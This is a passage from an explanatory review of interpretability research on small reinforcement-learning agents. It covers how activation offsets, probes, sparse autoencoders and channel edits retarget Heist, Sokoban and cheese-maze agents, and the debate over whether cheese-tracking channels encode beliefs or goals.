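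A later layer can easily read an object's identity from the strength of a single channel. Suppose a channel's activation a is 1 at a red key, 2 at a green key and 3 at a blue key. A later layer could compute

g(a) = ReLU(a − 1) − 2 × ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3).

This gives 0 for the red key, 1 for the green and 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the blue, so g detects green keys although no channel in the earlier layer does. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a network doesn't need one channel per key.

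### Adding a constant to a whole layer

If activation strength identifies the target, changing all the activations by the same amount might change which target the agent pursues. The researchers tested this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same number, or offset, to every activation in a layer. They varied which arm held each object between trials.

| Layer | Offset | Object collected first |
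|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The agent still navigated well, although it more often collected nothing at the most extreme offsets. The gem was the hardest target to select, with a best result of 50% from an offset in the first layer.

An offset is the same at every position, so it contains no information about where the green key is. The agent still found the green key in whichever arm it was, so later layers must have gotten its location from the unedited differences between positions. The edit changed which object the agent went for and left the network's information about places largely intact. In the cheese maze, by contrast, Mini and colleagues retargeted the agent by marking a place, and the agent went there.

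It is less clear why a particular offset selects a particular key. The red key needed a positive offset in conv2a but a *negative* one in conv4a, and the invented example doesn't explain the negative one. In that example, adding 1 everywhere would raise the green key's activation to 3, and a later layer that responds to 3 would treat it as the blue key. By the same logic, larger offsets should select the red key. The researchers acknowledge that it's hard to know in advance which values will select which object. The percentages in the table are the best results from a sweep over many offsets, so new trials at the same offsets might give somewhat lower ones.

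### Negative activations and places still to visit

The researchers then tracked the channel averages through whole episodes and found that the averages jumped each time the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

In maps of this channel, strongly negative activations follow the maze's corridors and cover the areas the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the activations around it rise from strongly negative to nearly zero.

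This suggests an explanation for the offsets. Early in an episode, the agent has yet to visit much of the maze and the activations are very negative. Adding a positive number makes them look more like activations from later in the episode, when the agent has already collected the blue key and should be looking for the green one. This fits the switch to the green key in conv4a, but not the switch to the red key at a negative offset, which should make the activations look like those from earlier in the episode. The researchers remain uncertain about that result.

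#### Setting a region to zero

To test whether the negative regions affect behaviour, the researchers set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the cross-shaped maze. The maze stayed the same, so the agent could still enter any arm. In every trial it went to the unedited arm, even when the blue key was in one of the others. When the researchers moved the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

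The summary of the thesis describes the negative activations both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future targets until the agent is ready for them. These descriptions don't fit together well. If the activations suppressed a target, setting them to zero should make the agent more likely to go there. The agent stayed away, which supports the first description.

Setting a region to zero removes the negative values, but it also removes any positive signal for the key or for an open corridor. The agent would then avoid the region if any of these had been attracting it. Moving the objects between arms doesn't separate these possibilities, because the edit erases the signal for whichever object is there. Setting only the negative activations to zero would be a better test.

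The meaning of negative values also varies between agents. They mark obstacles in the Sokoban agent and unexplored corridors in the Heist agent. In channel 55 of the cheese-maze agent, they seem to be mostly noise.

### Reading the target from each layer

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer, one to identify the current target and one to identify the direction of movement.

| Identified correctly | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
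|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researchers describe a network that works in two stages. The convolutional layers identify the target, and the last three layers, which are fully connected, turn it into a direction. Accuracy for the target supports this description, peaking at conv3a and declining afterwards. Accuracy for direction fits less clearly, because it is already within four percentage points of its peak at conv3a and drops at conv4a before rising again.

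The result for fc3 is odd. The researchers suggest that both kinds of information disappear there because the network compresses them into action probabilities and a value estimate. But action probabilities are largely probabilities of moving in each direction, so direction should be easy to read with a probe on a layer that contains them.

A probe could also score 99.3% for "current target" by detecting which keys remain, even if nothing in the network represented a target as such. Because the order is fixed, the blue key is the target whenever it is still in the maze, and the green key is the target when the blue one is gone and the green one remains. The offsets could be used to check this. If an offset sends the agent to the green key while the blue key is still there, a probe on a later layer should output "green" if it reads the agent's target, and "blue" if it only reads which keys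 remain.

### Sparse autoencoders

The network may have a separate feature for each target but spread each one over several channels, so that no single channel shows it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, with a penalty that keeps most of those features at zero for any one input. If several features share channels, the autoencoder may be able to separate them.

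The researchers trained five sparse autoencoders on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many features as the layer has channels. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. Like the channels, the features responded to several objects at different strengths, rather than each responding to a single target.

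The researchers also edited single features. In a fork-shaped maze with one object at the end of each arm, they set one feature to a chosen value at one position and recorded which object the agent went for. The same feature could send the agent to different objects depending on the value. They had found the same pattern when editing channels.

They take this as confirmation that the network really uses strength coding and that the coding isn't a side effect of several features sharing a channel. That conclusion depends on how sparse the autoencoders were. Each autoencoder for a 32-channel layer has 128 features, and 64 would be enough to copy every channel, with one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values. Such a copy would reconstruct the layer perfectly and have the same strength coding, so the near-perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoders found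 the best way to divide up the activations.

DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, applied sparse autoencoders to another game-playing network, which estimates the future reward of each action in a simple task, and found several features that people could interpret. The Heist result is therefore unlikely to reflect a general failure of the method on reinforcement learning agents.

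### Steering vectors for keys

The Cape Town researchers also tried to push the agent towards or away from particular objects using steering vectors like the cheese vector. They report that these vectors, and many other kinds of edit, were far less effective than offsets at controlling which object the agent chose.

*The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides from Wei's 2023 student project for the MIT PRIMES programme, reports a more encouraging result. Wei used the same method as for the cheese vector to make a "key vector" for an agent that plays DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent needs a key to open a door. According to the slides, subtracting this vector makes the agent avoid the key, even after the agent has moved from the square where Wei calculated the vector.

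This evidence is weak because the slides give no success rates and list replicating the results in the new environment as future work. Wei's agent also encounters only one key. Even if the key vector works as described, it would show that a vector can hide a single object, as the cheese vector does, not that it can make an agent choose one key over another.

Another attempt to redirect an agent with several possible goals had limited success. In *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent*, the researcher looked for a general ability to reason towards a goal that could be redirected to a new target, but instead found what the post calls "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes".

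### Should anyone expect a "blue key" channel?

The later convolutional layers of this Heist agent probably have no channel that is active only for the blue key. Channels that respond strongly to the blue key would also respond to the other keys and the gem. Labelling one of them "blue key" from its strongest examples would repeat the mistake that Hilton warned about in CoinRun. Setting such a channel to zero could affect the agent's response to every target, so a drop in blue-key collection would not support the label.

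In the first layer, by contrast, the researchers found five channels that each detected blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, five that did so for red keys and three for the gem. The network therefore starts with fairly specialised detectors and combines their signals later. The 20.0% for conv1a is puzzling, because a probe on the whole layer can use those same channels. The most likely explanation is that the two measurements test different tasks, since detecting a blue key somewhere in the image is easier than working out which of several objects is next.

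The researchers suggest that agents with one target may represent it differently from agents with several. That is reasonable, because a network with only cheese to find can dedicate a channel to it, while a network with four targets can save space by sharing channels among them. But the two agents also differ in other ways. The cheese-maze network has three times as many convolutional layers and was trained on 100,000 levels, and its game has no fixed order of targets. Training the small network on the cheese maze, or the large one on Heist, would show whether the number of targets explains the difference.

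Most of the Heist results also come from one saved copy of one network. The researchers checked other copies and found the negative regions in them too, but the roles of individual channels changed during training, so channel 18 may have a different role in a copy saved earlier or later.

Setting a region to zero keeps each activation within its normal range, but most of the successful edits to single channels needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researchers say that these edits reveal structure in the network's weights and may not reproduce how it normally selects a target. They also caution that the offsets might redirect the agent through a mechanism it never uses in ordinary play.

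### Chosen concepts and channels in Sokoban

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a Sokoban-playing network represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. Labels based on the concepts people expect to find in a plan may or may not match the way the network divides it up.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers chose two concepts before examining their agent: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Linear probes could read both. The researchers then edited the activations along the probes' directions to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. For the agent's own route, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer,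 compared with about 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. For the route of a box, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with about 4% to 32% for random edits.

The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues started from the channels instead, inspecting all 96 in a similar network. It found 20 that represent where boxes will move and 10 that represent where the agent will move, each for a single direction. These correspond well to the two chosen concepts. But the network also distinguishes moves it will make soon from moves it will make much later, which neither concept does. Another 29 channels combine several directions, and 21 have no clear label.

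The mismatch affected how well edits worked. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits along a probe's direction. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the agent's moves.

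Sokoban agents thus have channels dedicated to particular directions, while the Heist agent has none dedicated to particular targets in its later convolutional layers. The rules of the games may partly explain this difference. Any Sokoban box can go on any target, so the network has little need to tell the targets apart, but it must distinguish "left" from "right" at every square along a path.

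## Whether a cheese channel holds a goal or a location

Mini and colleagues call the cheese-tracking channels of the n = 5 maze agent "goal representations". In the March 2023 post that first presented the work, they also describe a "motivational API" inside the network, by analogy with the interface one program uses to control another. A reader of the post asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader thought this was at least as likely, because moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's information about the cheese's position.

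Editing channel 55 to mark a square in the maze sends the mouse there whether the channel holds a belief about where the cheese is or a goal. If it holds a belief, the edit misleads the agent about the cheese's location without changing its goal, whereas if it holds a goal, the edit changes what the agent pursues.

### The researchers' replies

Grietzer replied that the channels encoding the cheese's position seem to start different computations, each of which makes the agent more likely to go to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Some evidence supports this. Edits to channels 55 and 42 affect the agent differently, and Mini found, using integrated gradients, that later layers use the two channels very differently. But Grietzer calls each channel a "perceptual gate", and a channel that activates when cheese is visible still carries information about cheese. Whatever makes the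 agent seek the cheese could be in the later layers, and the researchers said they did not yet understand how those layers use the channels.

Another of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a location that depends on the cheese's position, if there is any cheese. By this definition, changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. The researcher added that any motivation must consist of simple operations, so someone who looks at just one operation can always say that it only records where the cheese is.

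That is a fair point about how motivations must be built, but the definition is very broad. Moving the real cheese redirects the agent better than any of the edits do, and nobody would call the yellow pixels in the image a motivation. So retargeting alone can't show that a channel holds a goal.

The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would be enough to control a more capable agent. To make such an agent put red balls in a blue basket, someone would need to know which false belief leads to that behaviour, and there may be no reliable answer if the agent's plans are complicated. The reader would keep the word "values" for parts of an agent that do allow this kind of control. The researcher agreed, and said the work was meant more to explain how training forms motivations than to control agents by editing them.

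### Four readings and their predictions

"Belief" and "motivation" are too vague to test, but four narrower readings lead to different predictions. If a cheese-tracking channel is a percept, strong activation means only that something cheese-like is visible at the corresponding position. If it is a location, it supplies the cheese's position to any later computation that uses it, such as the choice of move or the value estimate. If it is a target, it marks the place the agent is heading for, whatever is there. If it is a priority, its strength determines how heavily the agent weighs the cheese against other attractions, such as the corner.

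| Reading | Marking an empty square | Subtracting the cheese vector | When the agent ignores cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percept | The agent goes there if it would go to real cheese there | Has the same effect as hiding the cheese at that place | The channel still follows the cheese |
| Location | The agent does the same, and its value estimate changes too | Has the same effect as hiding the cheese, including on the value estimate | The channel still follows the cheese |
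| Target | The agent goes there, however far it is from the corner | Leaves the agent without a destination | The channel marks the corner |
| Priority | The agent's route hardly changes | Makes cheese count for less wherever it is, while adding the vector makes it count for more | The channel responds weakly |

Marking an empty square often attracts the agent, which is consistent with the channels encoding a percept, a location or a target. The failures are evidence against a target, because they occur mainly in places where the agent also tends to ignore real cheese. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed, without measuring it, that editing about eleven activations would send the agent to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. If the channels marked the agent's target, both figures should be close to 100%. Channel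 55 also tracks cheese that is far from the corner, even though the agent often ignores such cheese. If the channel marked a target, it would have marked the corner when the agent ignored the cheese.

The results for the cheese vector are consistent with it representing a percept of the cheese or the cheese's location. Subtracting the vector has much the same effect as hiding the cheese at one place, and adding it has almost no effect, which is evidence against it representing a general priority for cheese.

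One reader proposed finding where the agent starts to plan its moves by subtracting the cheese at successive layers. Subtracting it from the image's pixels would trivially hide it, so the subtraction should also work in every later layer that is still decoding the image, and stop working at the layer where planning begins. The researchers tried several layers before choosing one, but they don't report how well the subtraction worked in each.

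#### Percept or location?

These results don't show whether the channel holds a percept or a location. An agent with memory could retain a location after the cheese went out of sight, but this network has no memory and must recompute the cheese's position from every image. The remaining test is whether several computations use the same channel. Researchers could mark an empty square in the channel and check whether the value estimate changes as it would with real cheese there. Mini and colleagues report only the effects on the agent's moves.

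*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 study of a maze agent, offers indirect evidence. Every layer of the network encoded the presence of cheese, but this information affected behaviour only in certain parts of the maze. Nearby cheese had the most influence in the later layers, particularly the fully connected layer just before the value output. The network therefore seems to use its information about cheese only in some situations, as one would expect if that information were a location. The study doesn't show that the information comes from the eleven channels.

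#### A priority for one place

A narrower version of the priority reading is still possible. The activation strength at a position might determine how strongly that position attracts the agent, which would explain why the cheese vector doesn't transfer to distant cheese.

Some part of the network makes the cheese's influence on the agent depend on where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues show one maze where the agent makes a detour of four squares to get the cheese on its way to the top-right corner, and another where it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese that is farther from the corner. If channel 55 sets the strength of this influence, its activation should be weaker for the cheese the agent ignores. If the activation is equally strong in both mazes, the difference probably arises elsewhere, for example in later layers. Comparing the activations would take little work, but the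 researchers don't report doing so.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* offers another way to separate beliefs from goals. It decodes a map of the grid from the model's activations, then checks whether the model's moves are optimal for that map as well as for the real grid. An agent with a wrong map can miss its goal even though its moves make sense given that map. In the cheese maze, researchers could train a probe to decode the cheese's position and apply it to runs where the agent heads for the corner. If the probe gave the correct position, it would be less likely that the agent went to the corner because it lacked that information, although a probe can also decode information that the policy doesn't use.

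### What shard theory adds

Shard theory describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on action, called shards, that become active in different contexts. When a computation leads to reward, training strengthens it in similar situations. An agent rewarded for reaching cheese near the top-right corner might acquire one shard that favours moving towards visible cheese and another that favours moving towards the corner, and its next move would depend on which is more active. The theory's supporters contrast this with an agent that has a single fixed objective and plans how to achieve it.

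The maze work was the project of a shard theory team that Turner led in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. One of the researchers wrote in a reply that they would not have tried the project or its edits without the theory. In the same reply, the researcher listed the theory's claims about such agents: they have several goals that depend on context, past rewards help to predict which goal a situation will activate, and each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", that researchers can influence separately. The researchers consider the circuits that channels 55 and 42 activate to be examples of subshards.

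Supporters' strongest argument is based on how the n = 5 agent was trained. The n = 1 agent always earned the reward by going to the corner, but the n = 5 agent still had to touch the cheese after reaching the 5 × 5 block. If training selected the goal that earns the most reward, the n = 5 agent should have learned to go to the cheese everywhere. It learned a mixture instead, and one of the researchers wrote that this refutes very confident versions of the view that training selects for reward-maximising goals.

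A critic doubted that anyone holds the view in that form, since it implies that a policy that memorised its training data would nearly always win. The agent's policy as a whole also earned the reward in training, where it reliably reached the cheese. The result is evidence against expecting one simple goal, but it doesn't show that selection for reward failed.

Another critic thought the mixed behaviour appears only in agents that often miss the cheese, and predicted that slightly better training would produce a pure cheese-finder. The researchers expected that many slight changes would not have this effect. In the same debate, a critic offered even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time.

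One of the theory's predictions has weak support. Before the project, Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment, which was to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for the number of steps. An agent concerned only with discounted reward should ignore straight-line distance. The first analysis found the predicted effect, but the coefficient for this distance changes sign between the published regressions. In a second set of 10,000 runs, including the distance also did not improve the prediction in some regressions.

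The maze results are good evidence that the agent's destination depends on context. They are weaker evidence that the agent has separate motivational parts, because a single computation that weighs several distances could produce the same choices.

### Forecasts made before the results

Shortly before the team published its findings, Turner asked readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under the username TurnTrout. The questions covered the agent's behaviour, the effects of edits, and what kind of goal the network contained. The team had also recorded its own predictions during the project, to guard against hindsight bias. The table gives selected answers from three readers.

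| Forecast, in per cent | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits can make the agent get the cheese 90% less often, without greatly reducing how often it reaches the corner | 70 | No answer | 66 |
| Linear probes halfway through the network can recover the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Editing at most 0.1% of activations can easily send the agent to a range of places | 60 | 20 | 62 |
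| The network plans towards a single objective | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| The agent has several goals, activated by context | No number | 60 | 20 |
| The agent has something weirder than either | 99 | 30 | 70 |
| Some influences on its decisions are stored in an obviously readable form | 99 or 15 | 50 | 90 |

Reader A's answer to the last question was 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but 15% if the readable signal had to be among the inputs to the final layers. Reader A also gave about a 12% chance that someone could edit what the agent is "trying to do" without affecting its general maze-solving ability, if this meant more than editing where it perceives the cheese. Reader A had therefore distinguished perception from motivation before the dispute over channel 55 began.

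#### How the forecasts turned out

Only some of the questions have clear answers. Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of the move towards the cheese by 96%, while the agent still headed for the top right. This suggests the forecasts of a 90% reduction were right, although they were about how often the agent gets the cheese, not the probability of a single move.

The edit to eleven channels changes about 0.03% of the activations in its layer, well within the 0.1% limit. It works poorly far from the agent's usual route, so whether it can send the agent to "a range of places" depends on how wide the range is. Another reader had predicted with 75% confidence that the team would find no edit to under 10% of activations that sends the agent to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. The researcher's rough guesses are that the edit succeeds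 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, which would make the prediction wrong for the top left and correct for the bottom right.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent has several context-dependent goals. This conclusion is an interpretation of the experiments, so it doesn't clearly settle the forecasts. The team had at first expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and had dismissed as exceptions any runs that fitted neither. They later decided that the agent's goals were richer than that, so "something weirder" remains possible.

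Channel 55 is only a partial answer to the question about readable influences. Changing it can change where the agent goes, but it marks the cheese even when the agent goes elsewhere, while TurnTrout's example was an activation that represents where the agent is "trying" to go. Betley later found readable channels close to the output, where Reader A had thought them unlikely, but those channels encode directions rather than destinations.

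The researchers said they did not have answers to every question and had included some questions to avoid giving away their findings. They promised a retrospective with their own answers, but the four-post series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023) does not include one.

### Looking for cheese channels in the n = 1 agent

The other maze networks allow a more direct test. The n = 1 agent of Langosco and colleagues ignores cheese placed away from the corner. If its network nevertheless has channels that follow the cheese around the maze, such channels can exist without any goal of reaching distant cheese. A careful version of the test would have four steps:

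1. Redraw many mazes with the cheese on different squares, and record the 128 channels at the layer where Mini and colleagues found theirs.
2. Score each channel by how often its strongest activation is at the cheese, using a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Score the channels of the n = 5 network and of an untrained network in the same way.
4. Set a high activation at an empty square in any channel that passes, and see whether the n = 1 agent goes there.

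The untrained network is a necessary baseline because even a random filter that happens to respond to yellow will produce a bright spot that moves with the cheese.

If the n = 1 network has cheese-tracking channels but editing them doesn't attract the agent, the channels would hold a percept or a location, and the two agents would differ in how later layers use it. If a strong edit did attract the agent, the network would have a working route from the channels to the agent's moves, but one that real cheese doesn't activate strongly enough. That would favour the narrower priority reading.

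Finding no such channels would be harder to interpret. It could mean that they develop together with the motivation to get cheese, or that training never required the n = 1 agent's network to detect cheese, because the agent could earn every reward by going to the corner.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Mini and colleagues leave the n = 1 and n = 2 agents out of their regressions and report no search for channels in either. Turner subtracted the cheese vector in the n = 1 agent, but that agent didn't seek cheese to begin with, so its behaviour couldn't show whether the network detects cheese. Trim and Grayston could find the cheese in one layer of their maze network only by comparing channels, so a search of the n = 1 network should also include combinations of channels.

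The nearest evidence comes from CoinRun, where *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did not ask until after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. This makes an empty result for n = 1 quite plausible, although the finding may not hold for every agent trained with its goal object in a fixed place, since the 2020 CoinRun network did respond to coins in some way.

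The n = 2 agent might therefore be more informative. The cheese was not always on the same square during its training, so detecting it was at least slightly useful, yet the agent doesn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. Cheese-tracking channels in its network would be evidence that detecting distant cheese and pursuing it are separate. Running the same search on the agents from n = 1 to n = 5 would show whether the channels appear at a smaller n than the pursuit does.
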